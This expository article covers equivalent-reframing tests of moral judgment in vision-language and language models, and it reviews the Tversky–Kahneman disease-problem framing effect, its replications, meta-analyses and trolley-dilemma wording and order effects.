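# Logically equivalent reframings of moral dilemmas as a test of vision-language models

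## What a reframing test is and what it is meant to show

A reframing test presents one moral dilemma in two wordings and checks whether the answer changes. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have studied how wording affects people's choices. AI researchers now apply the method to language models, including those that take images as well as text, to find out how much a model's moral verdict depends on the question's wording.

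In the trolley problem, for example, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and you can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it would hit one worker instead. You might be asked whether you should pull the lever and save the five, or whether you should pull the lever and kill the one. The rest of the story is the same, so a reader of either version knows that pulling the lever leaves five people alive and one dead. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave half of their participants dilemmas with a "kill" wording and the other half a "save" wording. People were more likely to agree with pulling the lever when they read about saving the five, as Demaree-Cotton (2014) recounts in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*.

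Each of these wordings is a *frame*, a way of describing a situation, its options or the question about it. An *equivalent reframing* is a new description that keeps every morally relevant fact and option the same. The test is fair only if the reframing is equivalent. If the second version also mentioned that the lone worker was a child, a changed answer might reflect good judgment.

### Why a changed answer counts against the respondent

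The principle at stake is *description invariance*, which says that a choice should not depend on which of two equivalent descriptions the chooser gets. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, ranked it among the most basic of the four principles behind expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Theorists were willing to weaken some of the other principles when experiments showed people violating them. Some gave up transitivity, which says that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Invariance seemed so obvious that most theories assumed it without stating it.

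Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, offered a practical way to apply the principle. If people recognise two versions as equivalent when they see them side by side, they should give the same answer whichever one they see alone. Respondents did not do this in a study of lung cancer treatments that Tversky and Kahneman use as an illustration. Some read that 90 of 100 surgery patients live through the post-operative period, and others read that 10 of 100 die during it. The later figures were likewise given as survival to the first group and as deaths to the second. Of those given the survival figures, 18% preferred radiation to surgery, compared with 44% of those given the mortality figures. Stating the same outcomes as gains or as losses is called *gain–loss framing*, and Tversky and Kahneman's better-known problem about a disease that threatens 600 lives also uses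 it.

People disagree about the right answers to moral dilemmas, but Demaree-Cotton argues that inconsistency reveals error even where the truth is in dispute. "Pulling the lever is wrong in the kill version" and "pulling the lever is not wrong in the save version" do not contradict each other on their own, since they concern different versions. They do once we add the premise that two cases cannot differ in moral status unless they differ in some morally relevant way. The change in wording is no more morally relevant than a narrator's Scottish accent, so someone who thinks the act wrong in the kill version has to think it wrong in the save version too. If they would have judged it *not* wrong in the save version, we can tell that one of the two judgments is mistaken without knowing which.

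Demaree-Cotton notes that even someone who denies that moral judgments are true or false can call a way of judging unacceptable if its verdicts change with the wording. A more serious worry is that calling a difference "morally irrelevant" is itself a moral claim. For this reason, Demaree-Cotton rejects a popular reframing that replaces "you" with a stranger named Jim. Readers know things about their own motives and abilities that they do not know about Jim's.

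A changed answer shows that something went wrong, but a model can also give the same wrong answer to both framings. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) call this kind of coherence a floor for AI systems rather than a target. They define a coherent policy as one that gives the same verdict while the morally relevant features stay the same, and responds when those features change in a way that matters.

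### How a vision-language model gives a verdict

A *vision-language model* (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text together and answers in text. A common design uses a vision encoder to convert the image into numbers, which a large language model processes along with the words. The language model then writes a reply one small piece of text at a time. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each piece is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable next piece.

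*Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical set-up. The model gets a picture, a short accompanying text and an instruction to evaluate the morality of the behaviour shown. It must reply with only a capital letter, choosing between (A) "Not morally wrong" and (B) "Morally wrong". Human annotators have labelled every case, so the researchers can compare the model's verdict with the human label. To measure stability, they can instead compare it with the model's own verdict after some change to the input.

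Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, ask for "only yes or no" instead. They generate scenes in the style of a sandbox video game, with the text of the dilemma inside the image, and present each dilemma as plain text, as the model's own caption of the image, and as the image itself. They report how often the model chooses to act, which they call the action probability. This is a different measure from that of Liu and colleagues, who ask whether behaviour is wrong. Demaree-Cotton left studies of what people would choose to do out of her tally of human framing effects because she considered choosing a course of action and judging its moral status to be different tasks. Pooling the two kinds of study would be unwise for models too.

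Forced choice makes verdicts easy to count, but it can also produce verdicts that a model would not otherwise give. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), four text models judged personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When the researchers removed the instructions and answer labels and sent only the story, 21% of the replies contained no verdict. With a fixed set of labels, almost every reply had one. A single-letter answer may also reflect a habit of saying "yes" or of picking the first option. It therefore helps to distinguish the verdict from the model's *stance*, which is the side it favours, and how strongly, once effects of the answer format are removed. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) argues that claims about a model's values are vulnerable in two ways when they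 rest on one frame and one forced choice, because the model may be sensitive to the frame and the format can record only a binary answer.

### Agreement, stability and repeatability

"Consistent moral judgment" can mean several things, and a model can have one without the others.

Agreement is the match between a model's judgments and people's. *MM-SCALE* (2026) pairs each picture with several possible actions and compares the model's ordering of those actions with human ratings. Even when the average human ratings of two actions differed by at least a point, VLMs ordered them as people did only 53% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

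A model is stable if it gives the same verdict across equivalent frames. Libert and colleagues built three scenarios. In one, a text-only AI agent monitors an industrial site where a chemical leak is developing, but it has been instructed to wait for legal review before intervening. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario, keeping every number and every morally relevant feature fixed, and ran each paraphrase 100 times. Rewording alone changed how often a model took a given action by as much as 99 percentage points. Both courses of action were defensible by design, so the researchers did not use a human answer key.

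Repeatability, which is narrower still, is whether a model gives the same verdict when it gets the identical prompt again. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each of 2,939 dilemmas through their models three times. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave the same verdict on all three runs in 96.1% of cases, and DeepSeek V3 did so in 86.6%.

Setting the temperature to 0 makes a model's answers to the same prompt largely repeatable, but it doesn't show how the model handles a new wording. A model can also be stable but useless. If it answers "morally wrong" to everything, it passes every reframing test but agrees with people only when they condemn the act. LLaVA-v1.6-34B came close to this when Yang and colleagues gave it dilemmas as images. It chose to act nearly every time, whether that meant sacrificing one life to save ten or ten to save one.

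Stability under one kind of change also does not guarantee stability under another. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* warns that a model's answers can stay the same under paraphrase but still depend on *question polarity*, meaning whether the question asks for approval or disapproval of the same act. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports a related result for a model made decisive by training. Its verdicts stayed the same under reordering, but the rate at which it accepted the user's framing of a situation rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. The rise is small, and accepting a user's framing is not quite the same failure as changing a verdict between equivalent frames, but a reordering test would not have detected it.

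### Measuring the change

In a *between-subjects* design, such as the kill and save experiment, different people see each frame. Participants can't notice the reframing because each sees only one version, but the researcher never observes any individual changing their mind. In an example invented by Demaree-Cotton, 90% of the people who read frame A call an act right, compared with 20% of those who read frame B. She infers a 70% chance that a randomly picked respondent would have judged differently under the other frame.

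That figure is correct only if everyone who switches does so in the same direction. The same percentages would appear if 80 people in every 100 switched from "right" to "wrong" and 10 switched the other way, in which case 90 in 100 would have changed their answer. A between-subjects gap therefore gives only the minimum share of people whose answers would change.

In a *within-subjects* design, the same people answer both frames, so the researcher can count the changes directly. If 100 people answer both versions and 25 give different answers, the researcher knows which 25. The drawback is that people may remember their first answer and repeat it to look consistent, although Kahneman and Tversky report that violations of invariance persisted even when the same respondents answered both versions within a few minutes. With a model, a researcher can avoid this problem by presenting each frame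 in a new conversation, so that nothing carries over from the last one.

The usual summary of a within-subjects test on a model is the *flip rate*, the share of dilemmas on which the verdict changes between two versions. If a model judges 200 dilemmas in both frames and 30 verdicts differ, the flip rate is 15%. If 15 of those flips go in each direction, the model approves of the same number of acts in both frames, so a comparison of average approval rates would show no difference.

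When people answer on a scale, psychologists often report *Cohen's d*, the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. Suppose people rate pulling the lever from 1 (clearly wrong) to 7 (clearly right). The save group averages 4.6, the kill group averages 4.0, and the standard deviation within each group is 1.5. Then d = (4.6 − 4.0) / 1.5 = 0.4, which by the usual convention lies between a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5). Cohen's d is harder to interpret for models, because the standard deviation in a human sample reflects how much people differ from one another, while in 100 runs of one model on one prompt it reflects only the model's randomness. That randomness may be close to zero, in which case even a trivial shift produces a very large d.

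The natural baseline for a flip rate is the *noise floor*, the flip rate when the identical prompt is repeated. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva put it at 8.3%, averaged over their four models. Small surface edits, such as changing the weather in a story, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which they treat as noise. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped clearly more, 24.3%. Their floor counts any disagreement among three runs, and two runs would disagree less often, so comparing surface edits with this floor somewhat favors the models.

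Libert and colleagues subtract the variation expected from chance. If a model takes an action with probability p, the share of n runs in which it does so has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. For p = 0.5 and 100 runs, that is a standard deviation of five percentage points, so a model that takes the action in 46% of runs under one paraphrase and 54% under another may be equally likely to take it under both. Chance is very unlikely to produce a gap of 99 points.

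### Three questions about any flipped verdict

The designs of reframing tests come from experiments on people, and some of those experiments may not replicate. A model that changes its answer between equivalent frames has a problem whether or not people do the same. But a failed replication would weaken the claim that the model had picked up a human bias, and it would remove much of the reason for testing that particular wording.

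Two versions of a dilemma may not be equivalent, because writers can change the facts by accident and readers can reasonably infer different things from different wording. When the dilemma is presented in an image, a model can also misread it and so receive a different dilemma. Yang and colleagues checked for this by having each model copy out the text in the images. Most copies were nearly perfect, but GPT-4o-mini's matched the original only 67% on one part of the dataset, a score that also counts refusals as failures.

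A reframing test has to show that a model's verdicts change by more than noise. At temperature 0, repeating the prompt may not reveal that noise. If a model gives "wrong" a 51% probability and the alternative 49%, it will produce the same answer on every repeat, and the measured noise will be zero. Any flip then exceeds the measured noise, even one that an added comma could have caused. The reframing therefore has to flip more verdicts than a trivial edit does.

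## The Tversky–Kahneman experiment and its replications

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. The students, at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia, answered short questionnaires in the classroom. One group of 152 chose between two programmes to combat the disease, A and B. Another group of 155 read the same story and chose between programmes C and D.

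| Group | Programme | Stated outcome | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain frame (152 people) | A | 200 people will be saved | 72% |
| Gain frame | B | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that none are | 28% |
| Loss frame (155 people) | C | 400 people will die | 22% |
| Loss frame | D | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 78% |

Saving 200 of the 600 means that 400 die, so A and C are the same programme worded differently, as are B and D. Yet 72% of those who read about lives saved chose the sure programme, compared with only 22% of those who read about deaths. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal in other groups, including university faculty and physicians.

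### What the design controls

The sure programmes guarantee 200 survivors and the gambles yield 1/3 × 600 = 200 on average, so someone who cares only about the expected number of survivors has no reason to prefer either. Preferring A to B is still rational. *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (Kühberger, 2023) points out that expected utility theory allows a person to value a certain 200 survivors more than a one-in-three chance of 600. The theory does not allow the same person to also prefer D to C, because it assigns utility to outcomes, and A and C have the same outcomes, as do B and D.

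Equal expected outcomes make the test sensitive, because people who have little preference between two options are easier to sway. The switch would be inconsistent even if the gamble were a much better or much worse bet, because A and C would still be the same programme.

The effect might therefore appear only when the options are closely balanced. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, using 906 Chinese participants and a story about children made ill by a refinery leak. They set the gamble's expected outcome at about 0.8, 1 or 1.2 times that of the sure option. People chose the gamble more often in the loss frame in all three cases, by 26, 15 and 20 percentage points respectively. The gap was smallest when the options were balanced, but the differences between the three gaps could be due to chance.

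Because one option is sure and the other is risky, any shift in choices is either towards risk or away from it, and a theory can predict which. The instruction to treat the figures as exact scientific estimates is meant to stop readers from discounting them as guesses.

Respondents could not say that they were indifferent, and an indifferent person who picks A in one version and D in the other has not contradicted themselves. But if everyone were indifferent and picked at random, both groups would split evenly. A gap of 50 points means that the wording shifted choices in one direction, even if for some people it only broke a tie. The unequal gambles that Zhou and colleagues used do not clearly rule out tie-breaking, because their participants chose the gamble about equally often whether it was a good bet or a poor one, so many of them may not have been weighing expected numbers.

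Because the two groups were separate, no respondent could notice that A and C matched. If the groups were otherwise alike, the 50-point gap means that at least half of the respondents would have chosen differently in the other frame.

### Prospect theory's explanation

Tversky and Kahneman explained the result with prospect theory, their 1979 model of how people actually choose under risk. In this model, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional unit matters less the farther it is from that point. The difference between winning $10 and winning $20 feels larger than the difference between winning $110 and winning $120, and the same is true of losses. The graph of value is therefore an S-shaped curve, concave for gains and convex for losses. It is also steeper for losses, because losing a sum usually hurts more than winning it pleases.

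The wording of the disease problem changes the reader's reference point. Readers who see "saved" start from 600 deaths and count each survivor as a gain, while those who see "die" start from no deaths and count each death as a loss.

A simple function with the right shape is x^0.88. The exponent comes from cumulative prospect theory, the version that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992. Kühberger gives their median estimates as 0.88 for both gains and losses, with losses then multiplied by 2.25. If we leave out that multiplier and take the stated probabilities at face value, the sums are short:

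- **Gain frame.** The sure programme is worth 200^0.88, or about 106. The gamble is worth 1/3 × 600^0.88, or about 93. The sure programme wins.
- **Loss frame.** The sure programme hurts by 400^0.88, or about 195. The gamble hurts by 2/3 × 600^0.88, or about 186. The gamble hurts less.

Putting the multiplier back changes the second pair to about 438 and 418, and the gamble still feels like the smaller loss. So loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, doesn't change which option is preferred in this calculation, although people often cite it as the cause of the framing effect. The effect here comes from the curvature, because with an exponent of 1 both comparisons would be exact ties and the wording would make no difference.

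This is a simplification, because Tversky and Kahneman also held that people give moderate and high probabilities less weight than they should. If a 1/3 chance counts as 0.3 and a 2/3 chance as 0.6, the gamble's value falls from 93 to about 84 in the gain frame and rises from −186 to about −167 in the loss frame. Both changes strengthen the predicted effect. The exponent comes from choices about money, and people may not value lives on the same curve. Tversky and Kahneman called the theory approximate and incomplete, and accepted that it describes some individuals poorly.

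The calculation doesn't predict percentages either. Read literally, it implies that everyone chooses A and everyone chooses D. Kühberger objects that researchers usually test their results against an even split, reject it, and treat this as support for prospect theory. If they tested the same results against the 100% that the theory predicts, they would reject the theory too. Researchers can't decide between the two because neither theory specifies how much people's choices vary by error.

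Some of the evidence for reference points doesn't involve language. Kühberger describes an experiment in which Marsh and Kacelnik (2002) trained starlings to expect either one food pellet or seven. The birds then chose between a guaranteed four pellets and an even chance of two or six. Four pellets is a gain for a bird that expects one and a loss for a bird that expects seven, and the birds' choices shifted much as people's do. The experiment supports the idea that expectations shape attitudes to risk, but it cannot show that wording alone shifts a person's reference point in the disease problem.

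### Kinds of framing

Results from the disease problem do not automatically apply to other reframings. Kühberger uses a typology of three kinds of task that Levin, Schneider and Gaeth proposed in 1998. In risky-choice framing, people choose between options that differ in risk, as in the disease problem. In attribute framing, they evaluate something with one property described in either of two ways, such as ground beef that is 80% lean or 20% fat. In goal framing, a message encourages people to do something by stressing either the benefits of acting or the harms of not acting. For example, people might read in a leaflet that screening will catch a cancer early, or that skipping it could let one go unnoticed.

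Framing effects differ considerably in size. For attribute framing, Kühberger cites a meta-analysis that statistically pooled 25 studies about food. Positive wording greatly improved people's attitudes (Cohen's d = 0.82) but hardly changed what they intended to do (d = 0.05). For goal framing, large reviews of persuasive messages found effects of about 0.10, and Kühberger concludes that there appears to be no goal-framing effect.

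The explanations differ as well. The calculation above applies only to a choice between a certainty and a gamble, and judging beef by its fat content involves no gamble. The "kill" and "save" versions of the trolley problem also describe certain outcomes, so the curvature of the value function does not predict that people will judge them differently, though they might for some other reason.

Much of what researchers call framing doesn't test description invariance. *Emphasis framing* draws attention to different aspects of an issue, for instance by presenting aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as government spending. Those two descriptions give different reasons, so responding to them differently need not be inconsistent. In a count that Kühberger cites, about 60% of 380 framing papers from 1997 to 2007 used emphasis framing, and only about 20% used equivalent descriptions.

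Tversky and Kahneman also created an equivalent version of a gamble without swapping gains for losses, by splitting it into two stages. Players had a 25% chance of reaching the second stage, where they would get either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45. They had to choose before the game began, and 74% chose the $30. Other people saw the same odds in a single step, as a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, and only 42% chose the $30. One participant in ten played for real money.

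Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern with lives. In one version of an epidemic problem, there was a 10% chance that a dangerous virus was involved. If it was, 75 people would certainly die under one programme, and there was an 80% chance that 100 would die under the other. People answered as though the 75 deaths were certain, although their overall chance was 10%. They called this the *pseudocertainty effect*. It suggests that the order in which a dilemma presents its contingencies can matter as much as how it words the outcomes.

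### Direct replications

The best-known replication comes from the Many Labs project. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) tested 13 psychological effects with one standard procedure at 36 sites, 25 of them in the United States. All participants answered on a computer, some in laboratories and others online. In the disease problem, the researchers named the participants' own country instead of the United States and dropped the word "Asian" from the 1981 version's description of the disease.

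The effect replicated at about half its original size, with a d of 0.60 among 6,271 participants, compared with 1.13 in 1981. Because participants choose between two options, the effect is easier to understand in percentages. A d of 0.60 corresponds to roughly 64% of one group and 36% of the other choosing the same option, a gap of 28 points, compared with 50 in the original experiment.

The effect was statistically significant in 31 of the 36 samples, and no sample showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The five nonsignificant results are unsurprising, because many sites tested only 80 to 110 people, and a study of that size would fail to detect an effect of this strength about one time in five. Klein and colleagues found no more variation between sites than chance would produce, and no clear difference between American and foreign samples or between laboratory and online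 ones.

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated a shopping problem from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), not the disease problem. The two are easy to confuse because FORRT's page on the 1981 paper, part of an online atlas of replications, lists *Many Labs 2* among four successful replications of that paper. In the shopping problem, people are buying one cheap item and one expensive item, and they can save $5 on one of them by travelling 20 minutes to another branch. The total bill and the saving are the same whichever item is on sale. In 1981, 68% said they would make the trip when the discount was on the cheap item and 29% when it was on the expensive one. Among 7,228 new participants, the figures were 49% and 32%, with an effect size of d = 0.40. The effect was markedly smaller than in 1981, but it held up better than most in the project,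 where the median effect fell from 0.60 to 0.15.

One of the other two entries in the atlas concerns how people value information they own. In the other, Otterbring and colleagues (2021) used the disease problem and, according to FORRT, replicated the effect with both a real and a hypothetical disease.

*Online panels in social science research* compared participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, with those from Prime Panels, another recruitment service. On Mechanical Turk, 74% chose the sure programme in the gain frame and 41% in the loss frame. The figures were 64% and 37% among Prime Panels participants who had passed a screening test, and 65% and 43% among those who had failed it. The researchers found no reliable difference in effect size between the samples.

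### The pandemic replication

Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed answers from 88,181 people in 47 countries, collected between the end of March and the end of May 2020, when the disease problem was no longer far-fetched. They expected anxiety to make people more sensitive to the frame, and the effect was indeed larger than in Many Labs (d = 0.69 against 0.60). The odds of choosing the sure programme were about three and a half times as high in the gain frame as in the loss frame.

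It is unclear whether the pandemic caused the rise in effect size. Rachev and colleagues derived their d from an odds ratio, while the Many Labs figure matches a different conversion. Converting the Many Labs result from an odds ratio as well gives a d of about 0.65, assuming two groups of equal size. This would account for around half of the difference. The rise also appeared only among women.

Survey respondents who reported more stress or more worry about the virus showed larger framing effects, but the associations were tiny. Trust in the government's handling of the pandemic had no detectable influence, though the researchers had expected it to matter. The size of the framing effect also did not vary with how carefully people said they followed safety measures, so it would be rash to assume that rewording public messages would have changed behaviour.

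Rachev and colleagues found that the effect varied between countries, which Many Labs had not. The two results are compatible, because most Many Labs sites had too few participants to detect anything but large differences. The pandemic survey also had a weakness, since it recruited people through social media and almost three-quarters of those in the analysis were women.

Kühberger also cites Im and Chen (2022), who report an effect of similar size in more than 100,000 people from 49 countries. Their study used data from the same survey, so it is not a second independent replication.

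### What the meta-analyses add

In 1998 Kühberger pooled more than 200 effect sizes from studies with about 30,000 participants and reported an average d of 0.31. That average covers many kinds of framing task, so it is a poor estimate of the effect in the disease problem. A narrower analysis in 1999 covered more than 40 studies with tasks closely modelled on that problem. In those studies, 63% of people chose the sure option in the gain frame and 41% in the loss frame.

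Averages like these may be too high because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, a problem known as *publication bias*. Steiger and Kühberger (2018) reanalysed the data from the 1998 meta-analysis with p-curve, a method that corrects for this bias and uses only statistically significant results. Their estimate was 0.52, higher than the 1998 figure, and a separate analysis of studies published in 2016 gave 0.56. Kühberger takes the increase to mean that framing research has no publication bias, but it may reflect the change of method, because the 1998 average used all the results. Many Labs is better evidence on this point because its researchers reported the results from every site, so selective publication could not have inflated their estimate of 0.60.

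In the 2018 analysis, the average effect ranged from 0.16 to 0.91, depending on the features of the task and the study. There is therefore no single effect size to expect from a new version of the problem.

DeKay and colleagues (2022) studied that variation directly. According to Kühberger, they generated many small variants of the problem rather than repeating one version. The stakes could be human lives, animal lives, crops or money. The numbers grew or shrank by up to a factor of ten, the gamble used one of 13 probabilities, and the order and layout of the options changed. The frame still shifted choices by about 26 points on average, and the effect held across almost all of these variations. So the effect does not depend on the number 600, which most studies have copied.

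### Leaving out half of the gamble

The framing effect disappears when the risky option is also described incompletely. Normally, the risky option states both possibilities, a 1/3 chance that everyone is saved and a 2/3 chance that nobody is. The sure option mentions only the 200 people who live and leaves the reader to work out what happens to the other 400. Kühberger and Tanner (2010) tested a version in which both options are incomplete, and Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,119 people in China. The participants read four stories about environmental problems. In one, a disease threatens 12 species of fish, and the sure option saves four of them.

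The table gives the share of people who chose the risky option.

| What the risky option states | Frame | Kühberger and Tanner (2010) | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both possibilities | Gain | 30% | 44% |
| Both possibilities | Loss | 61% | 65% |
| Only the chance that all are saved, or all lost | Gain | 52% | 57% |
| Only the chance that all are saved, or all lost | Loss | 48% | 54% |
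| Only the chance that none are saved, or none lost | Gain | 23% | 31% |
| Only the chance that none are saved, or none lost | Loss | 78% | 76% |

When both possibilities were stated, the usual effect appeared, though it was smaller in China (21 points instead of 31). Removing the "none" half eliminated the effect in both studies, while keeping only the "none" half more than doubled it in China. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in two further studies that varied the probabilities and the expected outcomes.

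Prospect theory has trouble explaining this. Saving nobody has a value of zero, and two-thirds of zero is zero, so deleting "a 2/3 chance that none survive" should leave the gamble just as attractive.

*Fuzzy-trace theory*, which Reyna and Brainerd proposed in 1991, fits the results better. It holds that people reduce the numbers to a rough gist and compare the gists. In the standard gain frame, the options become "some are saved" and "some are saved or none are". These differ only in the unpleasant possibility that none are saved, so people take the sure option. In the loss frame, the options become "some die" and "some die or none do", and the possibility that none die attracts people to the gamble. Without the "none" half, both options reduce to the same gist, and people choose each about equally often.

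Fully describing the sure option has a similar effect. Kühberger reports that the framing effect disappeared when Druckman (2001) told people that 200 would be saved and 400 would die. When people in another experiment evaluated each option on its own, the frame changed their opinion of the sure option but had little effect on their opinion of the gamble. In that respect the disease problem resembles attribute framing, because a single partly described option sounds good in one version and bad in the other. Some researchers argue that readers take "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200", in which case the two versions may not be equivalent.

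A researcher who adapts the problem could remove the framing effect seen in humans without noticing, either by shortening the gamble to fit it in an image or by stating both how many people the sure option saves and how many die. If a model then gave the same answer in both frames, that would not be evidence that it resists framing.

### Explanations of who is susceptible

Attempts to identify which people are most susceptible to framing have had little success. Kühberger finds no consistent relationship with thinking style as a personal trait, despite the popular idea that framing works on fast, intuitive thinking and so should affect habitual deliberators less. Some experiments do report larger effects under time pressure and smaller ones when people have to think their answers through. Skill with numbers makes little difference, and age has at most a small influence.

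Cumulative prospect theory holds that people overweight small probabilities, so it predicts that the usual pattern will reverse when the probabilities are small, with people seeking risk when facing gains and avoiding it when facing losses. This reversal did not appear in the meta-analysis of tasks like the disease problem.

Studies disagree on whether the framing effect is weaker among people who already know the disease problem. About a quarter of the Mechanical Turk workers in *Online panels in social science research* had met the problem before, and they were as susceptible as the other workers. In the far larger pandemic survey, Rachev and colleagues found a smaller effect among the 6,946 people who recognised the problem than among the 69,370 who did not. Recognition probably weakens the effect somewhat without removing it.

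The size of the stakes may matter too. Researchers cannot run the disease problem for real, but they can frame real payments as gains or as losses from an initial sum. In one such experiment Kühberger describes, the usual pattern appeared only for larger payoffs. When little money was at stake, people simply took the gamble.

### A shift in groups

Replications with close variants of the disease problem find that people who read about deaths choose the gamble more often than people who read about lives saved, typically by 20 to 30 percentage points, but the majority choice need not change. When Zhou and colleagues tested a gamble with a 72% chance of success, 57% of people chose it in the gain frame and 76% in the loss frame, so most people gambled in both. Kühberger warns that such a result counts as a framing effect if researchers compare the two frames, but not if they require most people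 to avoid the gamble in the gain frame and choose it in the loss frame.

These percentages also can't be used to identify who is susceptible to framing, because each participant saw only one version. Kühberger describes the quarter or so of the original participants who chose against the trend as people who did not show the effect, but some who followed the trend may have been unaffected too. For example, someone who chose the sure programme in the gain frame might also have chosen it in the loss frame. The gap between the groups is only a minimum for the share of people whose answers would change, so it isn't directly comparable to a model's flip rate.

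## Which framing effects hold in moral dilemmas

Replications of the disease problem don't settle whether wording also shifts moral judgments. In that problem, people say which of two programmes they favour, whereas in tests of moral judgment they usually say whether an act is wrong, often with no gamble involved. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled the published experiments on gain–loss framing in moral scenarios. It kept 109 of 3,613 articles, covering 146 experiments and 49,564 participants. When different people read each frame, the average effect was d = 0.50.

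Most of the pooled data come from the disease problem, so how much they show about moral judgment depends on whether responses to that problem count as moral judgments. McDonald and colleagues excluded studies that asked only for a choice or a preference, but they included the disease problem. Demaree-Cotton applied a similar rule and left out both the 1981 disease experiment and the trolley experiment by Petrinovich and O'Neill. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, take the broader view that deciding what to do when other people's lives are at stake is a moral judgment.

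### Correcting for missing studies

McDonald and colleagues checked their data for publication bias by plotting each effect against its standard error, which measures how much the estimate could vary by chance. Small studies have large standard errors, so their results should scatter widely on both sides of the average. But the plot showed few small studies with weak effects and a large cluster of results right at the threshold of statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues suspect that journals rejected weaker results, or that some researchers adjusted their analyses until their results reached significance.

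They then applied a correction called trim-and-fill. It removes the most extreme small studies from the crowded side of the plot until the two sides match, recalculates the average, and restores the removed studies along with an invented mirror image of each. This added 93 invented studies, more than a quarter of the new total, and lowered the average effect to 0.22.

Trim-and-fill treats all of the lopsidedness in a funnel plot as a sign of missing studies, but a plot can also be lopsided because researchers with small samples tended to pick scenarios that produce strong effects. That could easily have happened here, because the results differed so much. I², the share of the variation between results that is not due to chance, was about 80%. McDonald and colleagues estimated the variance of the true effects at 0.10, a standard deviation of about 0.32. If the true effects follow a bell curve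 around 0.50, 95% of them lie between roughly −0.1 and 1.1. A single average, corrected or not, does not describe such varied effects very well.

The corrected figure also looks too low. The published between-subjects data contain 243 effect sizes, since some experiments supplied several. If every effect counts equally, another 93 would have to average about −0.5 to lower the overall average from 0.50 to 0.22. That would require dozens of unpublished experiments in which the frame had a strong effect in the opposite direction. Many Labs, which reported the results from every site, found no significant reversal of the disease problem's effect at any of them, so the correction is almost certainly too large for that problem. Other scenarios have no comparable check, and 0.22 could be about right for them.

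### Mostly one problem

Of the 243 effect sizes, 116 come from the original disease problem and 91 from modified versions, which might change the number of lives or replace the disease with another catastrophe. Only about 36 come from all other moral scenarios.

The average effect was 0.55 for the original problem and 0.46 for everything else. In a separate comparison, modified versions of the problem produced about the same effect as the original (0.53 against 0.54), so the other 36 effects must have pulled the 0.46 average down. If all the effects carried equal weight, those 36 would average about 0.28. This estimate is rough because the meta-analysis gave more weight to precise studies, but it suggests that gain–loss framing is much weaker when the scenario doesn't resemble the disease problem.

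Trolley cases fit awkwardly into this pool because both options have certain outcomes, so neither frame can favour a safe choice or a gamble. McDonald and colleagues counted sacrificing one person to save five as the equivalent of the safe choice, because Petrinovich and O'Neill had found people more willing to act under the "save" wording. A positive d in a trolley experiment therefore means that the result agrees with that earlier finding, not that it confirms prospect theory. Only the trolley experiments themselves can show whether wording affects trolley judgments.

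### Save and kill wording

Petrinovich and O'Neill described the effect of their two wordings as strong. According to McDonald and colleagues, the effect usually goes in the same direction in studies of trolley framing. Their examples of such framing include an experiment by Cao and colleagues (2017).

*Reliability of Moral Decision Making* reports a later study of 1,040 people, designed to fix methodological faults in the earlier work. Their choices in the trolley dilemma did not differ significantly between the two frames. Because a study can miss an effect if it is too small, the researchers also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out an effect big enough to matter. These tests confirmed that any effect was very small. An exploratory analysis suggested that the result might depend on what the rewording targeted, but this evidence weakened when the researchers varied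 their assumptions.

Save and kill wording has therefore produced mixed results, perhaps partly because of how much detail the text gives. The Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice* describes trolley experiments by Kusev and colleagues, in which setting out the full consequences made people more willing to sacrifice one person for five. In the disease problem, fully describing the sure option makes the framing effect disappear. The effect might also disappear in a trolley dilemma if both versions state exactly who lives and who dies, but this is a conjecture.

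### The order of cases

Philosophers call the lever version of the trolley problem *Switch*. In a companion case, *Footbridge*, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people find pushing the man much worse than pulling the lever. An *order effect* occurs when the verdict on one case depends on whether the other came first.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested the effect of case order on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields, who rated acts from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Flipping the switch scored 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came after a case in which someone pushes a hiker or drops a person into the path of a runaway boxcar (d = 0.62). On average, then, people rated the same act slightly good or slightly bad depending on what they had read before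 it. Ratings of the push changed little, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second (d = 0.18).

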